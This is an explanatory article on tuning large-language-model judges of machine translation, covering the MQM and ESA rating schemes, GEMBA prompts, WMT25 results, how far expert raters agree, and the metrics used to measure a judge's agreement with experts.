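# Tuning a language model to judge machine translation: agreement with expert ratings and overfitting of the prompt

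## Expert ratings and language models as judges of translation

Machine translation evaluation means rating computer-made translations on how well they keep the meaning of the source text and how well they read. Developers use the ratings to compare systems and to decide whether a new version is fit for release. The field's most trusted ratings come from professional translators and linguists. Since 2023, researchers have also used LLM judges, which are large language models that receive a source text, a translation and written instructions (the prompt), and return a rating, usually with the errors found or an explanation. A team that has some expert ratings can rewrite the prompt until the model's ratings resemble the experts'. It is harder to establish whether the resemblance holds on translations that no expert has seen.

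The main reasons to automate the rating of translations are to save time and money. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's main comparison of systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems for the 2025 edition, WMT25, but could afford human raters for only about half of the 30 language pairs (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For English to Italian alone, seven raters produced 7,740 ratings at about 100 seconds each, or more than 200 hours of work.

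In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists rate English to Russian translations under a detailed protocol with five levels of severity. They estimated that one expert pass over 10,000 segments (a segment is a sentence or paragraph with its translation) would take about 3,542 hours and cost $48,920. An LLM judge that handled each segment in a single call cost from $20 with Gemini 3 Flash to $385 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheaper ratings are useful only where they agree with those an expert would have given.

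### What an expert produces: MQM and ESA

An expert can give a segment a score, mark the parts of the translation that are wrong (error spans), and add a comment. Older campaigns collected only the score. Under direct assessment, the official WMT method from 2017, raters scored each translation from 0 to 100. This is quick, but the scores are noisy, and developers cannot tell from them what went wrong. The two schemes now in common use both add error spans.

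Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, leaves the score to arithmetic. The expert reads the source and the translation and highlights each error span. Each span then gets a category from a two-level list (accuracy/mistranslation, say, or fluency/grammar) and a severity. In the guidelines that Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, gave their raters, an error is minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better. It is major if it seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or decreases its usability. The expert never picks a number. A formula adds up penalties, and with the WMT25 weights, which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, set out, it is:

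MQM score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

A translation with no errors scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Other weights are also in use. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a version that deducts 25 points for a critical error, such as text that isn't a translation at all, and 0.1 for a minor fluency error. MQM scores from two projects are therefore comparable only if both used the same weights.

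Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error categories and restores the direct score. The rater first highlights every error and labels it minor or major. For omitted words, the rater marks a "missing" tag in the interface. The rater then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The guidelines describe four points on the scale: no meaning preserved (0), some meaning preserved (33), most meaning preserved with few grammar mistakes (66), and perfect meaning and grammar (100).

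A gardening sentence from the ESA study illustrates both schemes. The English is "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." One system translated it as "Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt", in which *Kohlköpfe* means "cabbages" and *Schmalz* means "lard". Under MQM, both words are accuracy/mistranslation errors. If the expert rates both as major, the score is −5 − 5 = −10. If the expert rates *Kohlköpfe* as minor because cabbages are close enough to collards, the score is −1 − 5 = −6. The ESA rater in the study gave the segment 17 out of 100.

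Another segment from the same study shows why a direct score is useful. "I've entered the burrata dimension" became "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben", where the German verb means to type something in. The system chose one wrong verb, but the German verb form has two parts, so the rater marked two spans. Counted as two major errors, they give −10 again, while the ESA rater gave 70. Length also distorts the formula's result. Repeating a text that has two major errors doubles its penalty, though its quality is the same.

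The weights have empirical support. Kocmi and colleagues found that weights of 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one best reproduced their raters' direct ESA scores. The direct scores still agreed somewhat better with an independent set of MQM ratings than scores computed from the same raters' error marks did. ESA was also quicker, at 34 seconds per segment against 49 for MQM. Translators or bilingual speakers could do it, whereas the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage. However, ESA does not break errors down by type.

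WMT25 used ESA for fourteen language pairs and MQM for two. ESA is still changing. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), raters mark and score several translations of the same text at once, in steps of 5, with fuller descriptions of what each band of scores means. Neither MQM nor ESA requires a comment, so teams that want the reason behind a mark have to request one ("*Schmalz* is lard; chard is *Mangold*"). Such comments can be more useful than the score to anyone who later writes instructions for a model. Experts also disagree, often about the same segment, so any single rating is one of several possible opinions.

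### The first LLM judges

The earliest LLM judge of translation, GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment), used a language model to do direct assessment. Kocmi and Federmann presented it in February 2023 in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*. Their prompt named the two languages, gave the source and the translation, with or without a human reference translation, and asked for a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). GPT-4 put pairs of translation systems in the same order as the MQM experts 89.8% of the time with a reference and 87.6% without one. MetricX XXL, the best existing metric in the comparison, reached 85.0%. Models older than GPT-3.5 were useless as judges because they either guessed or failed to return a score.

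Without a reference, GPT-4 gave about 60% of all segments a score of 95, so a 95 carried little information about any one segment. Averages over thousands of segments still separated the systems because the better ones received more 95s.

Two methods from later that year replaced the single score with error spans. In August, *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) presented AutoMQM, which the team ran on Google's PaLM-2 models. The model lists each error with its severity and category, and a program computes the score by the MQM formula. The method worked only when the prompt included demonstrations, which are rated translations given as examples. Without them, the output was uninformative or hard to parse. The team took the demonstrations from earlier WMT expert ratings and balanced major and minor errors among them. On single segments, AutoMQM agreed with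 the experts better than a plain request for a score did, and it marked more than half of the words that experts had marked as part of major errors.

AutoMQM needed expert ratings for every language pair. GEMBA-MQM (Kocmi and Federmann, October 2023) avoids this by using the same three demonstrations for all languages: one English to German, one English to Czech and one Chinese to English. With GPT-4 as the judge model, it came first at ranking translation systems in the 2023 WMT metrics comparison, on test data its designers had not seen.

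In outline, a GEMBA-MQM prompt contains:

- a role and a task (the model is an annotator of translation quality and has to identify errors);
- the three demonstrations, each a source text and translation with the errors already listed;
- the names of the two languages, the source segment and the translation to rate;
- the permitted error categories, such as accuracy, fluency, style and terminology, with subcategories;
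- definitions of critical, major and minor errors.

The model returns a list of errors in the same form as the demonstrations. The English-to-German demonstration is an apology from a customer service agent, who cannot discuss an order without the account holder's permission. The errors listed for it are below, with the WMT25 weights added.

| Marked text | What is wrong | Category | Severity | Points |
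|---|---|---|---|---|
| involvement | an English noun where a German verb for "discuss" belongs | accuracy/mistranslation | major | −5 |
| the account holder | missing from the German | accuracy/omission | major | −5 |
| wäre | wrong verb form | fluency/grammar | minor | −1 |
| dir | informal "you" to a customer | fluency/register | minor | −1 |
| Total | | | | −12 |

The original output has no column for what is wrong, but later prompts add one. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) uses a version of GEMBA-MQM in which the model answers in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, and explains each error. For an omission, the model leaves the error span field empty and names the missing phrase in the explanation. The ESA prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), adapted from the guidelines for human raters, also requires the positions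 of the first and last characters of each span, so that a program can compare the model's marked spans with the experts'.

The definitions of severity are worth checking before reusing one of these prompts. The ESA guidelines class grammar that could be better as a minor error, while the AutoMQM prompt classes grammatical errors as major and keeps minor for smaller imperfections and matters of opinion. A model following the AutoMQM prompt could therefore deduct five points where the expert deducted one for the same error.

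Prompts also differ in whether a fixed rule or the model sets the final score. In GEMBA-MQM, a rule converts the errors into a score. In the later GEMBA-ESA, the model marks the errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100 itself, as a human ESA rater would. Zhan and colleagues tried both methods with the reasoning model QwQ 32B and found hardly any difference in average agreement with the experts (68.3 by rule, 68.1 by the model), though scoring by the model took considerably more computation.

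### LLM judges at WMT25

By 2025, LLM judges were a regular part of the field's main comparison of translation systems, but the official ranking came from human ratings. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ran GEMBA-ESA with two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. For most language pairs, they averaged the results with those of three trained metrics, which are smaller neural networks fitted to past human ratings. They used this automatic ranking to choose which systems, typically 18 per language pair, went on to human evaluation.

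The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall. The LLM judges do not seem to be the main cause of this disagreement. For English to Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, and Command A also scored Gemini higher, by 79.5 to 76.3. The trained metrics lifted Shy-hunyuan-MT to first place. The organisers had a separate concern that GEMBA-ESA could give inflated scores to some systems, because some participants had used it as a reward in training.

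Ranking whole translation systems is easier than rating single segments. At WMT25, large language models were the best at ranking systems, but Lavie and colleagues found that on single segments they did worse than three older, much simpler metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. A judge's success in ranking systems is therefore weak evidence that its ratings of individual segments can be trusted.

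Most of the judge models named so far are now old. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for the WMT26 test set. The judge rates adequacy (whether the translation preserves the meaning) and fluency separately, without a reference translation. WMT (2026) continued to use human evaluation for the official comparison.

### A team with 400 rated segments

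Most teams that want an LLM judge have fewer resources than the organisers of WMT. Suppose a team has 400 English to German segments from 40 documents. Experts have given each segment a score and a comment, and the team wants an LLM judge to rate 10,000 more. At the rates that Popov and colleagues estimated, the 400 ratings would have cost about $1,960, and expert ratings for the remaining 10,000 would cost 25 times as much. So the team uses the 400 segments to learn what to change in the prompt, and they are also its only evidence that the changed prompt works.

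The team writes a first prompt, compares the model's ratings with the experts', reads the comments where the two differ, rewrites an instruction and runs the judge again. Agreement on the 400 segments rises. Overfitting is a gain in agreement on the expert sample that does not carry over to new translations. It happens when the prompt comes to fit peculiarities of those segments or their raters rather than what experts would mark in other texts.

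An earlier version of Kocmi and Federmann's GEMBA-MQM prompt had a category for locale conventions, such as the local format of dates and currencies. They removed it after noticing that the model misused it in output for Czech and German, for instance by flagging "Euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge model, accuracy in ordering systems then rose from 81.3% to 83.0% on the Czech and German data. Over all fifteen languages in the same collection it fell from 78.6% to 78.4%, so accuracy on the other thirteen must have fallen, and on the WMT22 test set it fell from 89.8% to 86.5%. They kept the change because the model was not using the category for the errors they had meant it to catch. That reason is defensible, but anyone who had checked only Czech and German would have reported an improvement.

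## How far experts agree with one another

The team tuned its prompt to match 400 expert ratings, but other experts would have given different ratings. In *Contrastive ESA*, raters saw one translation at a time and scored it from 0 to 100. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average, and one rater's two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7. A judge's score that is ten points from an expert's is therefore about as close as the same expert's second score would be.

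Most collections of ratings don't show this uncertainty because only one person rated each translation. Raters marked 561,481 errors in the human evaluation at WMT26, but only 19.2% of the combinations of segment and translation system have more than one rating, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

### Three groups of raters on the same 600 translations

Popov and colleagues collected English to Russian data that show the uncertainty in the ratings. They took 300 English segments from WMT24 and WMT25, favouring difficult ones on which the translation systems differed, and paired each with two translations. Three experts from a pool of 35 professional translators, all of whom had passed an editing test and an interview, independently rated each of the 600 translations. Assessors, who were native Russian speakers with good English but no translation training, studied the same training materials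 as the experts and also rated the translations. The third group of ratings was the ESA ratings that WMT had already gathered. The median time per segment was 14 minutes for experts and 5 minutes for assessors, while raters at WMT25 took about 68 seconds.

The team used two of the three expert ratings as the reference. They compared the third expert's ratings, and everyone else's, with each of the two and averaged the results. The main measure is span F1, which combines recall (the share of the reference errors that a rater also marked) with precision (the share of the rater's marks that match a reference error). Two marks match if they overlap by at least one character. All figures below are percentages.

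| Rater | Recall | Precision | Span F1 | Recall of major errors | Picks the better of two translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A further expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Assessor, two translations side by side | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| Assessor, one translation at a time | 31.8 | 46.4 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 65.0 |
| WMT rater | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 26.6 | 42.7 |

Even a carefully selected expert with plenty of time marks fewer than half of the errors that a colleague marks. The experts agreed with most of the errors that the WMT raters marked, but the raters missed about seven in eight errors. Ratings like these are a poor target for tuning because the comparison counts a false alarm whenever the judge correctly reports an error that the rater missed. Revising the prompt to raise agreement will therefore make the judge report fewer errors.

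A companion study suggests that the raters and their working time matter more here than the rating scheme. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had in-house raters repeat the ESA task from WMT24 with nearly the same instructions and interface. These raters spent 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the WMT raters. Experts using a more detailed scheme spent 6.31 minutes and marked 4.66 errors. The experts' scores separated eight sets of translations into seven statistically distinct groups, while the WMT scores separated them into two.

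### What raters disagree about

Missed errors seem to account for the largest share of the disagreement. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to correct a finished set of MQM marks. Translators correcting their own marks deleted only a tenth of them, but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Those correcting a colleague's marks deleted 25% and 21% respectively. They thus kept at least three-quarters of a colleague's marks, sometimes with changes, although experts working alone find fewer than half of each other's errors. They may have kept some marks out of reluctance to overrule a colleague, a problem discussed below.

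Disagreement about where an error begins and ends matters less. If a match earns credit only in proportion to the overlapping text, the expert's span F1 in the English to Russian data falls from 45.5 to about 40. Popov and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to match marks that described the same error, wherever they began and ended. Agreement then rose to 53.1, which still leaves nearly half of the errors unmatched.

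Even when experts find the same error, they can disagree about how severe it is. Of the major errors in the reference (levels 4 and 5 on a five-level scale), the further expert marked 65.3%, but only 54.0% at level 3 or above. This expert therefore gave one of the two lowest levels to about one in six of the major errors they found. *LQM* (2026) also reports weaker agreement on severity than on error category, in 377 items that two people rated. Where their spans overlapped, Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.681 for the broad error category and 0.427 for severity. Under the WMT25 weights, one disagreement between minor and major changes a segment's score by four points.

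A rater's leniency shifts all of their scores. On the same segments from the translation system Dubformer, the WMT raters in the companion study gave an average score of 90.5 and the in-house raters 76.0. A constant difference like this does not change the order of translations, and simple arithmetic can remove it afterwards, but adjusting the scores cannot recover an error that nobody marked.

Experts can reasonably disagree about some translations. Giving them more time won't settle whether a stiff but correct sentence contains an error, and fluency accounts for 57% of their marks in the English to Russian data. In the WMT23 ratings that *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* examines, span F1 between human raters was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.19 for awkward style and 0.07 for wording that did not suit the context.

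Experts can disagree about whole translations in the same way. The experts in the companion study gave Dubformer 83.7 for accuracy and a human translation 80.8, but for fluency they gave the human translation 87.1 and Dubformer 84.1. A rater who cares most about meaning and one who cares most about style would rank the two translations in opposite order, and both would be right. The team has to decide which quality matters more for its purpose and state this in both the rater guidelines and the prompt.

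### Agreement by scheme and language pair

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* covers 70 language pairs rated under MQM, from a private collection of long web texts, and 14 rated under ESA, from the WMT25 data. It compares human raters with one another and with four judge models, all given the same prompt without demonstrations. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance and negative when raters systematically contradict each other. By convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667. Agreement among human raters fell below that on nearly every language pair under both schemes. The few exceptions under MQM included Russian to English and Chinese to English.

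In the table, the figure before each slash is the number of cases in which the model agreed with the human raters significantly better than they agreed with one another, and the figure after it is the number in which the model did significantly worse.

| Scores compared | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, from English (19 pairs) | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 16 | 1 / 4 |
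| MQM, into English (19 pairs) | 1 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 8 |
| MQM, neither language English (32 pairs) | 20 / 2 | 19 / 4 | 3 / 21 | 9 / 6 |
| ESA (44 combinations of pair and domain) | 8 / 20 | 3 / 32 | 3 / 28 | 6 / 23 |

Gemini's 20 wins are less impressive because they came on language pairs without English, where human agreement was lowest and so easiest to beat. Under ESA, people usually agreed with one another more closely than any of the models agreed with them. A claim that a judge "matches human agreement" means little without the level of human agreement.

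High agreement can also be misleading. For English to Egyptian Arabic, agreement among the human raters exceeded 0.90 in every domain. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the raters scored them 0, as instructed. The high alpha mostly reflects that one easy decision. All the judge models had the same instruction in their prompt but gave these translations high scores, and their agreement with the raters was negative. For English to Maasai, agreement was very low among people and models alike.

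For English to Hindi and English to Thai, two rounds of human MQM ratings agreed with each other at about chance level or below. Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests something went wrong in one of them. A team can use a model this way to find suspicious batches, but a person still has to read the translations to learn which batch has the faulty ratings.

In the WMT23 data, experts agreed more on serious errors than on minor ones (span F1 of 0.45 against 0.33), but across the 70 language pairs they agreed less on serious errors (0.20 against 0.27).

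### Why a judge can exceed the agreement between experts

Agreement between two experts is a useful reference level for a judge. It is not an upper limit, because both experts make errors and the comparison counts the errors of both. Suppose each rating is the translation's true quality plus an error of the rater's own, independent of everyone else's. If the true quality has variance V and the errors have variance E, the correlation between two raters is

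r = V / (V + E)

A judge that returned the true quality exactly would correlate with a single rater at √r, which is higher than r. If V equals E, two raters correlate at 0.50 and the perfect judge reaches 0.71. Against the average of three raters, a fourth rater would reach 0.61 and the perfect judge 0.87. Real raters share some habits and blind spots, so these numbers are only an illustration, but a judge can agree with raters more than they agree with one another, and such a result doesn't prove a mistake.

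Popov and colleagues therefore treat expert agreement as a target, not a "hard ceiling". With GPT-5.4 as the judge model, one of their tuned prompts reached a span F1 of 48.7, compared with 45.5 for the additional expert. But when credit was given in proportion to overlap, the expert led by about 40 to 35, because the model marked longer stretches of text.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, treated one set of MQM ratings as the ground truth and ranked other human ratings and automatic metrics by how well they agreed with it. On English to German from WMT23, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 scored 94.5 for ordering translation systems, while three further sets of MQM ratings scored 93.5, 93.2 and 88.9. The researchers advise against calling this human parity because the comparison rests on 145 segments, some of the human ratings may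 be poor, and a metric may rank higher only because its ratings resemble those of the particular people who supplied the ground truth. On another test set, a metric that assessed only fluency did as well as a human ESA rater. Weak human ratings had produced similar results before. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that most automatic metrics agreed with expert MQM rankings better than WMT's own human scores did.

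*Hy-MT3* (2026) compares ten human annotators with TransRubric, an LLM judge run ten times with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B as judge models, on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The judge's scores varied far less between runs than the human scores varied between annotators. But ten runs of one judge are more like one person rating the same translations ten times than like ten people rating them, and all ten runs can contain the same mistake.

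### When one person rated the whole sample

If a single expert rated all 400 segments, the team can't tell whether rising agreement reflects general standards or that person's habits. Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, measured how much a judge can gain by imitating one rater. For each translation, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro examples built from ratings of other systems' translations of the same source text. They measured agreement by character F1, which counts marked characters instead of whole spans, so their figures are not comparable with the span F1 above.

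With demonstrations from the rater whose marks served as the ground truth, the judge scored 45.7 for English to German and 57.5 for Chinese to English, well above the 35 to 39 that human raters scored against the same ground truth. With demonstrations from a different rater, the judge scored 30.8 and 38.8, and no longer had an advantage over the human raters.

In a control condition, the demonstrations came from the right rater but a different source text, and average F1 over the two language pairs was 27.1, against 51.6 with the same text. So the judge had mostly learned which phrases this rater objects to in this text, and much less a personal style that carries over to other texts. That is useful to a developer who tests new systems on the same texts year after year, which was the purpose of the method, but it would not help the team with 10,000 new segments. A written instruction might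 carry a rater's habit over to new texts. If the expert dislikes English loanwords and the team turns the comments into a rule against them, the judge will apply the rule to every text. Finkelstein and colleagues studied only demonstrations, so they did not measure how large this effect is.

The choice of rater also affects how competing methods compare. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 ways of detecting wrong words on 12 translation directions against several sets of human labels, and concluded that evaluating against a single annotator is brittle.

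### Several raters and consensus

Averaging several ratings is the simplest remedy. If raters' errors are independent, the average of three ratings has a third of the error variance of a single rating. The in-house raters in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* rated the whole dataset two more times, so that three different people rated each segment. The averaged scores varied less, and the ranking of systems moved slightly closer to the experts'. The raters still distinguished only six groups of systems, the same number as with one rating per segment.

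A team can pool the error marks of several raters. When Finkelstein and colleagues combined two raters' marks in the demonstrations, the judge's recall rose from 30.7 to 36.6 for English to German and from 41.3 to 53.9 for Chinese to English, but precision fell and F1 stayed the same. The researchers suspect that many of the apparent false alarms were real errors missed by the single rater who marked the test data. If so, better demonstrations won't raise F1 until the test ratings improve too.

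Agreement also depends on how the work is assigned. The assessors in the English to Russian data reached a span F1 of 42.8 when they saw two translations of a text together and 37.7 when they saw one, at slightly lower cost. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes a design in which the same three raters handle every system's translation of a document, so that a strict rater is equally strict with all systems.

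A second expert rating for all 400 segments would cost the team about $1,960 more. Rating only 100 segments a second time would cost about $490 and would be enough for a rough estimate of how far its experts agree. If the money comes from the same budget, the team would have to choose between more ratings per segment and more segments.

In consensus reconciliation, raters discuss their differences and settle on one list of errors. Popov and colleagues used this method for a separate pool of 8 source segments, each translated by 12 systems. They then compared ratings from different origins as demonstrations for GPT-5.2. Without demonstrations, span F1 was 39.3. It fell to 37.0 with WMT ratings and was roughly unchanged, at 38.8, with single-expert ratings. Only the consensus ratings consistently raised it. The demonstrations also used different texts, so discussion may not be the only cause.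 A consensus list doesn't show who disagreed about what, so a team should also keep the original ratings.

### Re-annotation and the risk of deference

In re-annotation, a rater receives finished marks and may delete, change or add to them, without meeting other raters. Riley and colleagues tested it on news texts from WMT23. Two raters working from scratch had a character F1 of 0.31 for Chinese to English and 0.32 for English to German. When one rater had revised their own marks and another had revised a third person's, agreement rose to 0.36 and 0.39. Agreement on which translation was better rose from 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese to English and from 0.57 to 0.66 for English to German. The two sets of marks had no rater in common, so one person's habits appearing in both can't explain the gain.

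Starting from a machine's marks takes less human work, because it requires only one human pass. Riley and colleagues used marks from GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro, and did not tell the raters where the marks came from. They compared the raters' marks with marks that one person had made and another had revised. For Chinese to English, character F1 rose from 0.33 when raters worked from scratch to 0.38 when they started from the machine's marks, and they needed 12% less time. For English to German, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.43, and they needed 2% less time.

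Raters may defer to error marks that are already there. To test this, the researchers added false major errors in places where none of three earlier raters had marked anything. Each covered one or two tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Raters left 12.8% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. Most raters left fewer than the average, but one left 78.8%. The rates are approximate because the test used only one document per language pair, but a team of two or three experts could easily include such a rater.

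Popov and colleagues found a smaller shift when experts who had already rated 600 other segments read reports that combined three judge models. The experts' marks rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, and their average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3. The reports contained 8.09 marks per segment and had an average score of 60.2, so the experts moved partway towards them. Nobody checked whether the revised ratings were more correct.

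Experts who edit a model's error marks keep some of its mistakes and miss some of the errors it missed. A judge built on the same or a similar model will then agree with the experts partly because their ratings contain the model's mistakes. The team can avoid this by having experts rate from scratch before they see the machine's marks, then letting them revise and saving both versions. The revised ratings are useful for finding missed errors and improving the guidelines, but the original ratings are a safer basis for measuring agreement.

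## Measuring agreement between the judge and the experts

Each time the team changes the prompt, it has to decide whether the judge's ratings have moved closer to the experts'. A judge can rank translations in the same order as the experts and still score all of them too low. It can also give the same score as the experts but mark the wrong words as errors. If the team tracks only one measure of agreement, a prompt change may improve that measure while making another worse.

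Suppose four systems translate the same source sentence, and the experts and the judge both score the results under MQM, where 0 means no errors:

| | Translation A | Translation B | Translation C | Translation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −1 | −1 | −6 | 0 |
| Judge | −2 | −3 | −9 | 0 |

### Correlation and average error

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If Eᵢ is the experts' score for translation i, Jᵢ is the judge's, and Ē and J̄ are the averages, then

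r = Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)(Jᵢ − J̄) / √[Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)² × Σ(Jᵢ − J̄)²]

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and here it is a nearly perfect 0.985. But the formula subtracts each set's average from its scores and divides by their spread, so r would stay the same if every score from the judge were ten points lower or twice as high.

A few extreme scores can also dominate r, as Lavie and colleagues point out. Suppose another judge gives the four translations 0, −1, −9 and −2. It ranks D, the only one without errors, below both A and B. Its correlation with the experts is still 0.93, because both give C by far the lowest score. In a sample of mostly good translations with a few very bad ones, r mainly reflects whether the judge scores the very bad ones much lower than the rest.

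The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two scores:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |Jᵢ − Eᵢ|

The judge in the table has an MAE of (1 + 2 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 1.5. None of its scores is higher than the experts', so it is also 1.5 points too harsh on average. A judge that is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient can have a large MAE and an average difference of zero, so the team should record both measures. Only constant harshness is easy to correct later.

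MAE also has a weakness, because it does not measure whether the judge distinguishes good translations from bad ones. A judge that gave −1 to every translation would have errors of 0, 0, 5 and 1, and so also an MAE of 1.5. When most translations in the sample are good, a prompt that makes the judge rate every one as nearly perfect can look like an improvement by MAE.

### Choosing the better of two translations

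Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the scores and looks only at order. For each pair of translations of the same source, the experts rate one higher or rate them equal, and the judge is correct if it does the same:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both sides tie) / all pairs

Four translations make six pairs. The judge in the table orders five of them correctly, so its accuracy is 5/6. It gets the pair A and B wrong because it scored them −2 and −3, while the experts gave both −1.

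Ties are common in MQM data, since every translation without a marked error scores 0. In the English to German ratings from WMT22, that was 53.5% of the translations. A judge that returns finely graded scores almost never produces an exact tie, so it would fail on all these pairs even if it rated the two translations almost the same. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, called tie calibration, which WMT25 used for single segments. Two of the judge's scores count as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, ε, and the evaluator picks the ε that gives the highest accuracy:

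acc*eq = the maximum over ε of [(pairs in the same order + pairs that both sides tie) / all pairs], where the judge ties i and k if |Jᵢ − Jₖ| ≤ ε

In the example, accuracy changes with ε as follows:

| Threshold ε | Pairs that the judge ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5/6 |
| 1 | A and B | 6/6 |
| 2 | A and B, A and D | 5/6 |
| 3 | A and B, A and D, B and D | 4/6 |

With ε = 1, the judge agrees with the experts on every pair, although none of its scores has changed. The threshold is fitted to the expert ratings. Fitting this one number raises measured agreement only slightly over thousands of pairs, but on a small sample it can account for part of an apparent gain, especially if ε is refitted for each new prompt. It is safer to choose ε on the tuning set and keep it fixed when testing on other data.

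Perfect pairwise accuracy also doesn't prevent the judge from scoring more harshly than the experts. If the team sent every translation that scores below −2 to an editor, it would send one (C) based on the experts' scores and two (B and C) based on the judge's.

WMT25 compared only translations of the same source and averaged the results over sources. Comparing translations of different sources would partly test whether the judge can tell which source is harder. Under MQM, for example, long segments collect more errors, so a judge could rank translations fairly well by length alone. To check for such shortcuts, Lavie and colleagues included a trained metric that receives only the source text. It gives all translations of a source the same score, so it can be right only where the human raters tied, and its accuracy was 0.193. The team with 400 segments has expert ratings for only one translation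 of each, so to use pairwise accuracy properly, it would need expert ratings of a second translation for at least some of them.

### Ranking translation systems

To compare whole systems, an evaluator averages each system's scores over many segments. Ordinary pairwise accuracy then counts how often the judge and the human raters prefer the same system. A coin-toss difference between two nearly equal systems counts as much as a clear one. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, also takes into account how certain each side is. For N systems, it is

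SPA = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ (1 − |pᴱᵢₖ − pᴶᵢₖ|), summed over all pairs of systems i and k

Here pᴱᵢₖ is a p-value from the human scores, the probability of seeing at least as large an advantage for system i over system k if the two were equally good. A value near 0 means i is clearly better, a value near 1 means k is clearly better, and 0.5 means the data favour neither. pᴶᵢₖ is calculated in the same way from the judge's scores. The WMT25 organisers estimated these values using a permutation test with 1,000 random resamples.

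If the human p-value for a pair is 0.02 and the judge's is 0.30, both sets of scores rank system i higher. Ordinary accuracy gives full credit, but SPA gives 0.72 because the judge's scores are much weaker evidence for that ranking. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the rankings differ and ordinary accuracy gives no credit, but SPA gives 0.90 because neither set of scores is good evidence of a difference.

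The two measures gave almost the same figures at WMT25, but SPA sorted the evaluators into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for ordinary accuracy. A team that uses only one translation system can't compute either measure.

### Scores at WMT25

The table compares the average results of some of the evaluators at WMT25 over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Command A received the same ESA-style prompt without demonstrations. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and GEMBA-v2 is an updated GEMBA that runs on GPT-4.1 mini. The other evaluators are not LLM judges. chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, while YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words in the two texts.

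| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Systems (SPA) | Segments (acc*eq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with reference | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER without reference | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Command A | no | 0.812 | 0.382 |
| GEMBA-v2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
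| Trained metric that receives only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

In the last row, a small neural network that never received the source text agreed with the human raters on single segments slightly better than GPT-4.1 did, though it was far worse at ranking systems. This is more troubling for LLM judges than the lead of the three simple reference-based measures there, because part of segment-level agreement evidently comes from how a translation reads, whether or not it is faithful.

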